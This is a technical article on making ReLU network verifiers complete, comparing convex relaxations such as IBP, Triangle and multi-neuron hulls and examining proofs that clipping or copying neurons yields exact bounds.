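# Making neural network verifiers complete by adding ReLU neurons or splitting the input domain

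## What a complete verifier has to compute

Neural network verification, often called certification, is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Interest in it grew after researchers showed in 2013 that a very small change to an input can make a network misclassify it. Testing cannot rule out such changes, because even a small neighbourhood of one image contains infinitely many images. Safety-critical control is another motive. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, they proved that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

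Convex relaxation can produce such a proof with little computation. The verifier encloses all the network's possible outputs in a convex set, which is easy to optimise over, and computes bounds from that set. The set tends to include outputs the network never produces, which makes the bounds looser than the true ones. The verifier can make them exact by rewriting the network with extra neurons that leave its function unchanged on the inputs of interest, or by splitting the input set into convex pieces and bounding the outputs for each piece separately.

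### The bounding problem

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function ρ(v) = max(0, v). It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU network f alternates affine maps, which multiply by a weight matrix and add a bias vector, with layers that apply ρ to every coordinate:

f = W_{L+1} ∘ ρ ∘ W_L ∘ … ∘ ρ ∘ W_1

The inputs range over a convex polytope X, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. X is usually a box in which each pixel may change by at most some ε. The verification problem is to find min f(X) and max f(X), for each output if f has several. An algorithm for minima is enough, since negating the last affine map turns maximization into minimization.

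Robustness fits this mould once one looks at differences between scores. Suppose a network gives an image x ten scores, one per class, and the highest score decides the answer. Let y be the correct class. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call the classifier locally robust around x if every x′ within distance ε of x gets that same, correct answer. The margin over a rival class i is f_y(x′) − f_i(x′), and the answer stays y as long as all nine margins stay positive. So the classifier is robust exactly when

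min over x′ in X of f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0, for every i ≠ y.

Subtraction is affine and merges into the last layer, which makes each margin the output of a ReLU network in its own right. Robustness of a ten-class network at one image thus comes down to nine minimisations. (The set X is a polytope here only if "distance" means the largest change in any one coordinate, or something similarly flat-sided. A Euclidean ball has a curved surface and falls outside this setting.)

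### Sound, complete, and hard

A verifier is sound if its bounds always contain every output that the network can produce on X. For a margin, this means that the reported lower bound never exceeds the true minimum. If the true minimum is 0.3, a sound verifier that reports 0.1 has proved robustness against that class. A lower bound of −0.2 would also be correct, but it doesn't show whether the network is robust, because the same number could come from a vulnerable network or from a loose bound. An adversarial attack gives upper bounds on the minimum margin, one for each perturbed image it tries, and a single negative margin proves that the network is not robust.

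A verifier is complete if it is sound and returns the exact minimum and maximum for every network and every domain in its scope. Even a crude relaxation is exact on some networks, but being inexact on a single network makes it incomplete. Baader and colleagues also describe a complete method as one that can decide any property given enough time, while an incomplete one gives up precision for speed. Knowing the exact minimum is enough to decide whether f ever falls below a threshold t, so the two descriptions agree for such questions.

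Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. An input that satisfies them is itself a short proof, since anybody can run it through the network and check. But when the constraints describe a violation, such as "x′ lies in X and the margin is at most 0", a verifier has to prove that no input satisfies them, and no comparably short proof of this is known in general. Exact verification is therefore coNP-hard, the term used by Mao, Zhang and Vechev in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can solve every instance in polynomial time.

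The most obvious exact method is to check every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it outputs 0. Once every state is fixed, the network is affine and linear programming can complete the verification. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues report that this growth is a problem in practice as well as in theory for solvers that enumerate the cases, and that encoding the problem as a mixed-integer program (with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU) causes similar trouble. Their own solver extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to ReLU constraints and splits on a ReLU only when necessary. It could handle the 300 ReLUs because many of them never needed a split.

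### From single intervals to hulls of whole layers

Convex relaxations avoid the enumeration. The verifier assigns a variable to every neuron, adds linear constraints that relate each layer's outputs to its inputs, and uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest output that satisfy all the constraints. Relaxations differ in which variables may appear together in a constraint.

Several of the definitions below come from *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks under Convex Relaxation* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024). An earlier version of the paper claimed that a relaxation which treats the neurons of a layer jointly is complete. The fifth version proves that it is incomplete, so it matters which version a statement comes from.

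The loosest relaxation in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which bounds each neuron only by its own interval. A ReLU whose input lies in [l, u] gets the output interval [ρ(l), ρ(u)], which is exact for a single neuron taken alone. For an affine layer y = Wv + b with v between the vectors l and u, the interval for y has centre W(l + u)/2 + b and half-width |W|(u − l)/2, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. IBP takes very little compute, but it ignores every dependence between neurons. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1] and we set a = x and b = x, then a − b is always 0, but IBP returns [−2, 2], even though no ReLU is involved. All the tighter relaxations below keep y = Wv + b as an equation, so they lose precision only at the ReLUs.

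The Triangle relaxation, which Mao and colleagues credit to Wong and Kolter (2018), encloses a single ReLU y = ρ(v) as tightly as a convex set can. If v lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the constraints are

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The two lower bounds extend the two branches of the ReLU into full lines. The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). On [−1, 1] the upper bound is y ≤ (v + 1)/2, and the three lines enclose a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. No single-neuron relaxation, which constrains each ReLU's output using only that ReLU's input, can be tighter on the same interval.

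The triangle is thickest at v = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −lu/(u − l), which is ½ on [−1, 1]. This thickness grows as l decreases or u increases, so loose intervals early in a network produce thicker triangles later on. DeepPoly needs less computation because it keeps the upper edge and only one of the two lower edges. Triangle ignores any dependence between the outputs of different ReLUs. Once the inputs are fixed, each output can take any value within its own triangle, regardless of the other outputs.

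Multi-neuron relaxations restore some of those links. Mao and colleagues identify k-ReLU (Singh and colleagues, 2019) as the first. It jointly constrains the inputs and outputs of a group of at most k ReLUs in one layer, all with inputs that can have either sign. With k = 1, it reduces to Triangle. It still leaves out the inputs of neurons outside the group, which can make the relaxation less precise because those inputs may depend on the ones inside.

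The relaxation Mk takes the convex hull of the layer's full input vector together with at most k of the ReLU outputs. In the 2024 version, each layer has one such group, and the remaining ReLUs get ordinary triangles. Mk can differ from k-ReLU even when only one ReLU in the layer has an input that can change sign. In that case, k-ReLU equals Triangle for every k, as noted in the fifth version, but M1 can still use information about that ReLU from the other neurons' inputs.

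P1, from the fifth version, is the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time. It takes the convex hull of a layer's whole input-output graph, which consists of all pairs (v, ρ(v)) with v in the relaxed set from the previous layer. A constraint may involve all of the layer's inputs and outputs, but no constraint directly links non-adjacent layers. Mao and colleagues prove in the same version that P1 is incomplete. On a given layer, Mk matches P1 once k reaches the number of ReLUs whose input changes sign, because the other outputs are affine functions of the inputs.

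Pr does the same over every r consecutive layers, so one constraint can link variables across all r layers. P1 is the case r = 1. If r equals the network's depth L, the relaxation takes the hull of the entire network's input-output graph, and its bounds are exact. This is because every point of the hull is a weighted average of true input-output pairs, and an average of outputs cannot fall below the smallest or rise above the largest. But describing that hull is at least as hard as the original problem. The fifth version also proves that the relaxation remains incomplete if r grows as a fixed fraction of L smaller than 1.

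### A network that is always zero

Mao and colleagues illustrate the gap between these relaxations with a network that computes ρ(x) − ρ(x) on [−1, 1]. The output is 0 for every x. The network's neurons compute a = x, b = x, c = ρ(a), d = ρ(b) and f = c − d.

IBP bounds both c and d within [0, 1]. The last layer has weights 1 and −1, so the interval for f has centre ½ − ½ = 0 and half-width ½ + ½ = 1, and IBP returns [−1, 1].

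Triangle does better because it keeps the equations a = x and b = x. Both c and d now have to lie between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2 for the same x. No constraint makes them equal, though. The largest difference puts c on the upper edge of its triangle and d on the lower edge of its own:

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x)

The right-hand side peaks at x = 0, where it is ½. Swapping c and d gives −½ at the other end, so Triangle returns [−0.5, 0.5]. (The 2024 version prints 1 and −1 as the single-neuron answer. Those are the IBP numbers; the triangle constraints in the same paper allow only half as much.)

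P1 relaxes both ReLUs together. The values that the network can produce for (a, b, c, d) are the points (t, t, ρ(t), ρ(t)) with t in [−1, 1], which all satisfy c = d. A linear equation that holds at every point of a set also holds at every weighted average of those points, and hence on the convex hull. So c = d still holds after the relaxation, and both bounds on f are exactly 0. M2 gives the same bounds. M1 can include only one of the two outputs in its joint constraint, so its bounds are again ±½.

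Treating the neurons jointly helps here only because the verifier computes the hull over the segment a = b. If it used the full square, with a and b ranging over [−1, 1] independently, the hull would be the product of two separate triangles, and imposing a = b afterwards would still leave [−0.5, 0.5]. Grouping neurons helps when their inputs depend on each other and the verifier uses that dependence when building the hull.

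| Relaxation | What one constraint on a ReLU layer may link | Bounds on ρ(x) − ρ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | a single neuron and constants | [−1, 1] |
| Triangle | one ReLU's input and output | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| k-ReLU with k = 2, hull over a = b | inputs and outputs of two ReLUs | [0, 0] |
| M1 | all inputs of the layer, one output | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| M2 | all inputs of the layer, two outputs | [0, 0] |
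| P1 | all inputs and outputs of the layer | [0, 0] |
| Pr | all variables in r consecutive layers | [0, 0] |

### Unstable neurons, activation patterns and branching

A neuron is unstable on a domain if its input takes both signs there; otherwise it is stable. If v ≥ 0 throughout the domain, then y = v, and if v ≤ 0 throughout, then y = 0. Every relaxation tighter than IBP represents either equation exactly, so stable neurons add no relaxation error. But a practical verifier has to work from estimates of l and u, and loose estimates make stable neurons look unstable. In the copying example, a ReLU with input a − b always receives 0, but a verifier using IBP would compute the interval [−2, 2] and apply the triangle relaxation.

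The activation pattern at an input lists which ReLUs are on and which are off. The network is affine on each set of inputs that share a pattern, so a ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n patterns, but some of these may not occur for any input. The zero network has two unstable neurons but, apart from the tie at x = 0, only two of the four possible patterns occur, because both ReLUs are on for positive x and off for negative x.

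Branch and bound uses a relaxation to compute bounds and splits the problem when those bounds may not be exact. As Mao and colleagues describe it in the fifth version, the verifier first bounds f on all of X. If those bounds are certain to be exact, it closes the problem. Otherwise it picks an unstable neuron with input z, creates one subproblem with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0, and repeats the procedure on each. When every subproblem is closed, the smallest of their lower bounds and the largest of their upper bounds are the exact bounds of f on X.

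With Triangle, the zero network needs only one split, on a, because the relaxation is exact on both subproblems. For x ≤ 0, both ReLU outputs are 0. For x ≥ 0, the constraints become c = a and d = b, so f = x − x = 0. This works only if the bounding method treats affine layers exactly. IBP does not, so for x ≥ 0 it bounds c and d separately by [0, 1] and still returns [−1, 1], with no unstable neuron left to split.

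Proving robustness often doesn't require finding the exact minimum margin. Baader and colleagues describe branch and bound as splitting the problem until fast incomplete methods can decide each piece. A lower bound of 0.1 on the margin proves robustness on a piece, even if the true minimum there is 0.3.

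## Adding neurons so that the bounds become exact

P1 works on a network's layers and never sees the function as a whole, so it can return different bounds for two networks that compute the same function. A loose bound may come from the way someone wrote the network down. Mao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.1 that a better way of writing it always exists. For every ReLU network f and every convex polytope X, there is a network g such that g(x) = f(x) for all x in X and P1 bounds g exactly:

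lower bound of P1 on g = min f(X),  upper bound of P1 on g = max f(X).

If f has several outputs, this holds for each of them separately.

The paper has given two proofs of the theorem. In the fourth version, from February 2026, g carries a copy of the input through every hidden layer. In the fifth version, g clips the output at its true minimum and maximum. The clipping proof is correct, but the copying proof has a gap, and its construction fails on a network with one input.

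### Clipping the output

Suppose f has one output, and let m = min f(X) and n = max f(X). Now append the clipping subnetwork

c(y) = m + ρ(y − m) − ρ(y − n)

and call the result g = c ∘ f. If y is below m, both ReLUs are off and c(y) = m. Between m and n only the first ReLU is on, so c(y) = m + (y − m) = y. Above n both are on, and c(y) = m + (y − m) − (y − n) = n. On X the value of f always lies in [m, n], where c changes nothing, so g and f agree there.

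By the time P1 reaches the two new neurons, it may have a range for y that is much too wide. This does no harm, because every real number y satisfies

0 ≤ ρ(y − m) − ρ(y − n) ≤ n − m,

whether or not the network can produce that y. The left inequality holds because y − m is at least y − n and ρ never decreases. The right one holds because ρ never rises faster than its input, and the two inputs differ by n − m.

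The outputs of the two ReLUs, p and q, satisfy 0 ≤ p − q ≤ n − m at every point of the layer's input-output graph. This condition is linear, so it also holds on the graph's convex hull, which is the set P1 works with. The final output is m + p − q, so P1 cannot return bounds outside [m, n]. P1 is also sound, and g takes both values m and n on X, so the bounds cannot be narrower and must be exactly m and n.

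The zero network ρ(x) − ρ(x) worked the same way. If f is constant on X, then m = n and the clip becomes m + ρ(y − m) − ρ(y − m), which is the zero network applied to y − m, plus the constant m.

The following network on X = [−1, 1], which comes from Mao and colleagues' proof that P1 is incomplete, will serve as a running example. It computes

h1 = ρ(x + 1),  h2 = ρ(x),  f = 2|h1 − 1| + 2|h2 − ½|,

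where each absolute value takes two ReLUs, |t| = ρ(t) + ρ(−t). The true range of f is [1, 3]. P1 returns [0, 3]. The pairs (h1, h2) at the two ends of the domain are (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the hull of all the pairs contains their midpoint (1, ½), where both absolute values vanish, although the network never produces that pair. With m = 1 and n = 3 the clip is

c(y) = 1 + ρ(y − 1) − ρ(y − 3).

At the spurious value y = 0 both ReLUs are off and c(0) = 1. P1 now returns [1, 3], which is exact.

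P1 already had the right maximum here, so the second ReLU has nothing to do. It matters for a cruder verifier. IBP bounds f by [0, 6], and at y = 6 the clip gives 1 + 5 − 3 = 3. A verifier could use IBP on all of f, switch to P1 for the last two neurons and still report exactly [1, 3]. The joint treatment of those two neurons does matter: with a separate triangle for each, and y anywhere in [0, 6], the bounds on g are [0.5, 3.5]. But the precision of the relaxation on f itself has no effect on the final answer. Everything the verifier needs is in the numbers m and n. (If the two limits act one after the other, as in n − ρ(n − m − ρ(y − m)), even IBP returns exactly [m, n], although Mao and colleagues describe exactness by augmentation as something single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve.)

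The clip adds one hidden layer and two neurons per output coordinate. A network with d′ outputs therefore needs 2d′ extra neurons, and each pair has its own limits. For example, a ten-class robustness problem with nine margins needs 18. The count does not depend on the depth or width of f or on the number of inputs.

Corollary 5.2 states that for any continuous piecewise linear function f of d real variables with one real output, and any convex polytope X, some ReLU network equals f on X and has exact bounds under P1. Arora and colleagues (2018) had shown that some ReLU network computes f, and Theorem 5.1 shows that this network can be converted into one that P1 bounds exactly on X. P1 can still give inexact bounds on some networks, but every such f has at least one network for which the bounds are exact.

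### Copying the input

The proof in the fourth version starts from the reasonable idea that P1's problem is its lack of constraints between distant layers. Deep in the network, P1 no longer has a direct link between the input and the values it is bounding. In every hidden layer, g therefore has d extra neurons, one for each input coordinate, that pass the input on unchanged.

A ReLU normally destroys negative numbers, but it can copy a number t that has a known lower limit u:

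ρ(t − u) + u = t  whenever t ≥ u.

X is bounded, so every input coordinate has such a limit. The next layer's affine map adds u back. The rest of g has the same structure and weights as f, and the output layer gives the copies zero weight, so g computes the same function as f.

This network is larger than the clipped one. If f has d inputs and H hidden layers, copying adds dH neurons. For a network with 784 inputs (an image of 28 by 28 pixels), five hidden layers and ten outputs, copying adds 3,920 neurons, while clipping adds 20.

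Mao and colleagues then argue that P1 computes the convex hull of the input-output graph of g. P1 imposes every valid linear constraint between the last hidden layer and the output, and because that layer contains x, these include every valid linear constraint between x and the output. The hull of a closed and bounded set has the same smallest and largest value in each coordinate as the set itself, so the bounds are exact.

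The last step is correct, but the word "valid" causes a problem. P1 computes the hull of the last layer over the relaxed set from the earlier layers, and a constraint is valid only if it holds on that whole set. The set may pair an input x with hidden values that the network does not compute at x, and keeping a copy of x alongside the hidden values does not remove these pairs.

The running example shows the failure without any added neurons. The input x is never below −1, so the neuron that copies it is ρ(x + 1), which is h1. The first hidden layer of f therefore already contains the copy that the construction requires, but P1 still returns 0 as the lower bound.

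The following calculation, which is not in the paper, carries out the whole construction. Add a neuron k = ρ(x + 1) to the first hidden layer, and one that copies k to the second. At the two ends of the domain, the first hidden layer holds

x = −1:  (h1, h2, k) = (0, 0, 0)
x = 1:  (h1, h2, k) = (2, 1, 2).

The midpoint of these two points, (1, ½, 1), is in the convex hull. Its third coordinate, k = 1, corresponds to x = 0, where the network computes h2 = 0 but the relaxed set allows h2 = ½.

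The second hidden layer consists of ρ(h1 − 1), ρ(1 − h1), ρ(h2 − ½), ρ(½ − h2) and the copy ρ(k). At the midpoint the first four are 0 and the copy is 1. Since f is twice the sum of the first four, it is 0 there. P1 cannot return more than 0, because the midpoint is in the set it received and the relaxation of the second layer must contain the true outputs for every point of that set. P1 also cannot return less than 0, because the relaxation keeps every term of f nonnegative. With two added copies, P1 therefore returns 0, while the true minimum is still 1.

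Lemma 3.2 of the same paper predicts this. If a network applies f1 and then f2, the lower bound from P1 is at most the minimum of f2 over conv(f1(X)). Adding copies replaces f1(x) with the longer vector (f1(x), x), but the second part of the network ignores the new coordinates when it computes the output. Dropping those coordinates from the hull of the longer vectors gives conv(f1(X)) again. This limit on the lower bound is therefore the same with and without the copies, for any f and wherever the network is cut.

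The example is one of many. To prove that P1 is incomplete, Mao and colleagues construct, for each T > 0, a network for which the best lower bound P1 can prove is at least T below the true minimum. Copying the input still leaves the bound for each of these networks off by at least T.

A copy of x can help check a bound afterwards, but copying neurons aren't needed for this because the input is already a variable in the linear program. When linear programming returns a minimum, it also returns values for all the variables, including the input. The verifier can run that input through the real network, and if the output equals the bound, the bound is exact. In the example, the solution above has x = 0, and f(0) = 1, so the check doesn't confirm the bound of 0, but it shows that the minimum is between 0 and 1.

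### How the claim about completeness changed

The first version of the paper, from October 2024, contained no augmentation theorem because Mao and colleagues believed that multi-neuron relaxations were complete without augmentation. It made two claims, both false. The first was that Mk gives exact bounds for every network with at most k unstable neurons in each hidden layer. The second was that a weaker relaxation, which takes the hull of each layer's outputs and discards their relation to the inputs, is exact for every network with at most k neurons in each layer. The running example disproves both, since it has at most four neurons in any layer and neither relaxation gives its exact minimum with k = 4.

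The first version of the paper then combined these results with a construction from Hanin's *Universal function approximation by deep neural nets with bounded width and ReLU activations* (2019). Hanin showed how to write any continuous piecewise linear function on [0, 1]^d as a network with layers of width d + 3, where at most three neurons in each layer are unstable. From this, the first version concluded that M3 could bound every such function exactly on a suitable network. The other d neurons in each of Hanin's layers are copies of the input. The paper therefore included input copies from the beginning, but their purpose was to keep the number of unstable neurons low.

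The mistake is in a lemma stating that a ReLU network maps every convex polytope to another convex polytope. If this were true, taking the hull of a layer's outputs would never add a point, and no error could build up from one layer to the next. Affine maps do have this property. For ρ, the proof describes the image ρ(S) of a polytope S as the part of S where no coordinate is negative. But ρ moves the other points of S by setting their negative coordinates to 0, and they can land outside S.

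In the running example, the first affine map sends X to the segment from (0, −1) to (2, 1). The part without negative coordinates runs from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the proof would stop there. ReLU maps the other half to the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Together the two halves form a bent line with its corner at (1, 0), and this set is not convex. The midpoint of its endpoints is (1, ½), the same spurious point that lowers the bound to 0.

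The first version included a worked check on the network x2 + ρ(x1 − x2), which computes the larger of two numbers in [0, 1]. The bounds in that check are correct, and the shortcut causes no error in this example because every point with a negative first coordinate moves to a point that was already in S.

The original claim would have had large practical consequences if it had been right. Mao and colleagues wrote that verifiers would no longer need branch and bound to find exact bounds, but also that nobody had implemented the two relaxations or knew how much computation they would require.

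In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Mao and colleagues describe the added neurons as "a polynomial number of carefully designed ReLU neurons" but do not specify which neurons they mean. The phrase suits the copying construction better, since dH grows with both the input dimension and the depth. It would be an oddly weak description of the clip, because 2d′ grows only with the number of outputs. The claim that such neurons exist is true in either case, since the clipping proof supports it and 2d′ is also polynomial.

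Mao and colleagues also mention a formalization in Lean, software that checks each step of a proof. Such a check is well suited to catching errors like the two above, where a step sounds plausible but fails. Lean only checks the proof of the formal statement, so a reader still has to check that the code defines P1 and a network as the paper does.

### The clip needs the answer first

Theorem 5.1 guarantees that g exists, but constructing g requires knowing m and n, the two numbers that the verifier was supposed to find. Exact verification is coNP-hard, so computing the clip's parameters is too. Mao and colleagues do not regard the augmentation as a practical method.

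Guessing the limits and letting P1 check them does not get around this. Let m′ and n′ be the guesses, with m′ ≤ n′, and suppose that P1 bounds the output of f by [L, U]. As long as the guesses enclose the true range of f on X, g equals f on X and P1 returns

[max(L, m′), min(U, n′)]

for g. In other words, it returns the better of its own bound and the limit it received. If a guess cuts into the true range, g is a different function on X, and P1 has no means of noticing, since it only ever sees g. On the running example, where L = 0 and U = 3, three pairs of limits have these effects:

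| Limits in the clip | Bounds from P1 on g | Does g equal f on X? | Are the bounds correct for f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | [1, 3] | yes | yes, and exact |
| 0.5 and 4 | [0.5, 3] | yes | yes, but the lower one is loose |
| 2 and 3 | [2, 3] | no | no, f goes down to 1 |

The third row can easily arise in practice. Suppose someone evaluates f at x = −½ and x = ¾, gets 2 both times, and takes 2 as the minimum. Between those inputs, f is below 2 and g equals 2. If the requirement is that the output stay above 1.5, P1 correctly proves it for g, but f violates it, for instance at x = 0.

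Clipping f from below at a limit t leaves f unchanged on X exactly when f never falls below t on X. Checking this is the original verification problem with threshold t, so a search over possible limits has to solve such a problem for every limit it tries.

Adding the constraint m ≤ f(x) ≤ n directly to the verifier's linear program would also make the bounds exact, without changing the network. But using that constraint requires a proof that it holds, and such a proof already answers the verification question. The clipping subnetwork encodes the same constraint in its weights, where it is harder to notice.

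Each domain also needs its own clipped network. In the example, f(2) = 7 but g(2) = 3, so the clipped network g no longer computes f on a domain that includes 2. On a smaller domain, g still equals f, but the range of f may be narrower than [m, n], so the old limits may not make the bounds exact. Verifying robustness around a thousand images would require separate limits for every rival class of every image.

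One might instead deploy g in place of f. This can be sensible when the output is a physical quantity with a permitted range, such as a steering angle. The clipped controller stays within the range on every input, and the certificate applies to the network in use, though the controller may still steer the wrong way within that range. Clipping a classification margin defeats the purpose of verifying it. A lower limit of 0.1 makes the margin positive for every network, including one that misclassifies half of X, without correcting any of the classifier's mistakes.

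### Extra variables in place of extra neurons

A verifier can also add something to its own optimization problem and leave the network as it is. This is how mixed-integer methods work. Take a single ReLU y = ρ(v) with v in [l, u] and l < 0 < u, and give it an auxiliary variable z that may only be 0 or 1. The standard encoding is

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y ≤ uz,  y ≤ v − l(1 − z).

When z = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and v ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. When z = 1, they force y = v and v ≥ 0, so it is on. The encoding is therefore exact. It needs lower and upper limits l and u on the neuron's input, but any correct limits work, however loose, so IBP is enough to compute them. The encoding does not depend on the minimum or maximum of f.

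If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program and is no longer exact. The two upper limits on y meet at z = (v − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(v − l)/(u − l). This is the upper edge of the Triangle relaxation, so the standard encoding with fractional z is the same as Triangle.

More auxiliary variables make the linear program tighter. Suppose that v = w·x + b, where x is the vector of inputs to the layer and ranges over a box X. An extended formulation splits x into two parts, x = x⁰ + x¹, one for each state of the ReLU. The "off" part x⁰ has to lie in X scaled by 1 − z, and the "on" part x¹ in X scaled by z. The remaining constraints are

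w·x⁰ + b(1 − z) ≤ 0,  w·x¹ + bz ≥ 0,  y = w·x¹ + bz.

For z strictly between 0 and 1, this describes a weighted average of a point where the ReLU is off and a point where it is on. Together, these averages form the convex hull of the pairs (x, ρ(w·x + b)), the tightest convex set for one ReLU and its full input vector. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2020) studies formulations this tight.

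Triangle and the extended formulation differ on y = ρ(x1 + x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. At the corner (1, −1) the true value is 0. Triangle uses only v = 0 and the bounds −2 ≤ v ≤ 2, so it allows y up to 1. A corner of the square is not an average of any other points in the square, so in the extended formulation both parts of x must be multiples of (1, −1), which allows only y = 0.

The extended formulation needs one auxiliary copy of the input vector for every ReLU, since the second copy can be computed as x⁰ = x − x¹. A layer of 100 unstable ReLUs with 784 inputs would need 78,400 extra variables. Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) offer a compromise in *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks*. They divide the terms of the sum w·x into N groups and add auxiliary variables only for the group totals. With one group the formulation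 is as loose as Triangle, and with one group per input it matches the extended formulation over a box. In the example above, the formulation allows y = 1 at the corner with one group, but only y = 0 with two. Mao and colleagues list both papers among the complete methods that solve a mixed-integer program.

None of these additions changes f, so the linear program always gives a correct bound for the original network, however few variables one adds. A poor choice of grouping makes the bound looser, while poorly chosen limits in a clip can make it false.

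The extra variables alone do not make the linear program exact, though. In the running example, h2 has only one input, x, so there is nothing to divide into groups and Triangle is already the hull. At x = 0 the linear program can still set z = ½ and h2 = ½, so the lower bound remains 0. Requiring z to be a whole number makes the bound exact. With z = 0 the constraints give h2 = 0, and the term 2|h2 − ½| alone contributes 1. With z = 1 they give h2 = x with x ≥ 0, so f = 2x + 2|x − ½|, which is at least 1. In both cases the linear program returns a lower bound of 1, the true minimum, without needing that value in advance. However, this requires going through both the on and off cases.

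## What single-neuron and multi-neuron relaxations can bound exactly

Theorem 5.1 concerns P1, a multi-neuron relaxation. In the fifth version of their paper, Mao and colleagues add that gaining completeness by rewriting the network is "impossible for any single-neuron relaxation". They base this on a 2024 theorem by Baader and colleagues about the function max(x1, x2). That theorem concerns networks whose bounds are exact on every box, whereas Theorem 5.1 requires exact bounds only on one domain X, chosen before the network. For a single domain chosen in advance, the claim is false, and IBP is a counterexample.

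### Two ReLUs in sequence

The clip in the proof of Theorem 5.1 needs a relaxation that treats its two ReLUs jointly. A single-neuron relaxation is enough if one ReLU feeds into the other:

g = n − ρ(n − m − ρ(f − m))

As before, m and n are the true minimum and maximum of f on X. The inner ReLU raises any value below m to m, and the outer one lowers any value above n to n. On X, f lies between m and n, so the inner ReLU outputs f − m, the outer one outputs n − f, and g = n − (n − f) = f.

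Mao and colleagues do not consider this arrangement, but its IBP bounds are easy to derive. Suppose IBP bounds f by [L, U]. Because IBP is sound, L ≤ m and U ≥ n, though the bounds may be very loose.

| Quantity | Interval from IBP |
|---|---|
| f − m | [L − m, U − m] |
| ρ(f − m) | [0, U − m] |
| n − m − ρ(f − m) | [n − U, n − m] |
| ρ(n − m − ρ(f − m)) | [0, n − m] |
| g | [m, n] |

L disappears at the inner ReLU, and U disappears at the outer one. The result is exact for every network f and every polytope X, and each step uses at most one neuron's interval.

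Triangle also returns [m, n], as does DeepPoly if it uses y ≥ 0 as the lower edge for unstable ReLUs. With the other edge, y ≥ v, DeepPoly may let the inner ReLU's output drop below 0, which can make the lower bound on g too low. Writing each ρ(t) in the clip as t + ρ(−t) fixes this. Baader and colleagues prove that DeepPoly with y ≥ v gives the rewritten ReLU the same bounds as it gives ρ(t) with y ≥ 0.

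Their 2024 paper also contains the clip itself, in a different role. They build a step that is 0 up to a point a, rises in a straight line to β at b, and stays there:

φ(x) = β − ρ(β − β/(b − a) · ρ(x − a))

They then prove that IBP bounds this step exactly on every interval. Setting a = m, b = n and β = n − m turns m + φ(f) into the two-step clip. This requires m < n, since the slope is undefined for a constant function. So the paper that Mao and colleagues cite for the impossibility already contained a way to make IBP exact on one domain. The two-step clip is no more practical than the one-layer clip, because it also requires knowing m and n in advance.

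### One domain or every box

Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if "it yields precise lower and upper bounds, that is for all boxes" inside the domain. The bounds for a single network must therefore be exact on every such box, not only on the full domain. In Theorem 5.1, the domain is fixed first, and the network may depend on it.

The every-box standard is closer to how people use verifiers, since they check one trained classifier around many images.

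The standard comes from a question about certified training, which uses a relaxation during training to produce networks that are easy to verify. IBP gave some of the best results, but on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small colour images, the best IBP-trained network in 2019 had an accuracy of 49.49% and was provably robust on 32.04% of images, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) asked whether this gap reflects a limit on what networks can do.

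They proved that this limit disappears if one accepts a small error. For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain and every δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the domain. The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice whose IBP bounds lie between 0 and 1. IBP returns exactly 1 for a subnetwork if f lies well above its slice everywhere on the box, and exactly 0 if f lies well below it everywhere. Only two slices near the minimum of f on the box and two near the maximum can cause an error, so each bound is off by at most δ. The construction keeps the outputs from exceeding 1 by using 1 − ρ(1 − x), the outer half of the two-step clip.

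The networks in this proof can be very large. For max(x1, x2) on the unit square with δ = 0.01, the construction needs 200 slices and a grid of 201 by 201 points. These points form the corners of about 400 million rectangles, and a slice may need a separate group of neurons for any of them. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions, with a construction that Baader and colleagues describe as more efficient.

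*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that, for a certain classification task with three points on a line, every ReLU network that classifies the points correctly has at least one interval that IBP cannot verify. This interval lies inside the range that belongs to one of the points, but it may come arbitrarily close to the border with the next class.

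IBP can prove less about networks with one hidden layer. In one example, the points 2, 4, 6 and so on have alternating labels, and the goal is to prove with IBP that a network gives each point's label on the whole interval of radius α around it. Mirman and colleagues show that this is impossible for every network with one hidden layer when there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. With α = ½, nine points are too many, even though the intervals are one unit apart. Some one-hidden-layer networks classify all these intervals correctly, but IBP cannot prove it. A deeper network can avoid this limit. Some continuous function equals 1 or −1 on each interval according to its label, and the 2019 theorem with δ = ½ gives a network for which IBP proves every sign.

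### Functions of one input

Baader and colleagues then asked which continuous piecewise linear functions can be represented by a network that the tighter relaxations bound exactly on every box.

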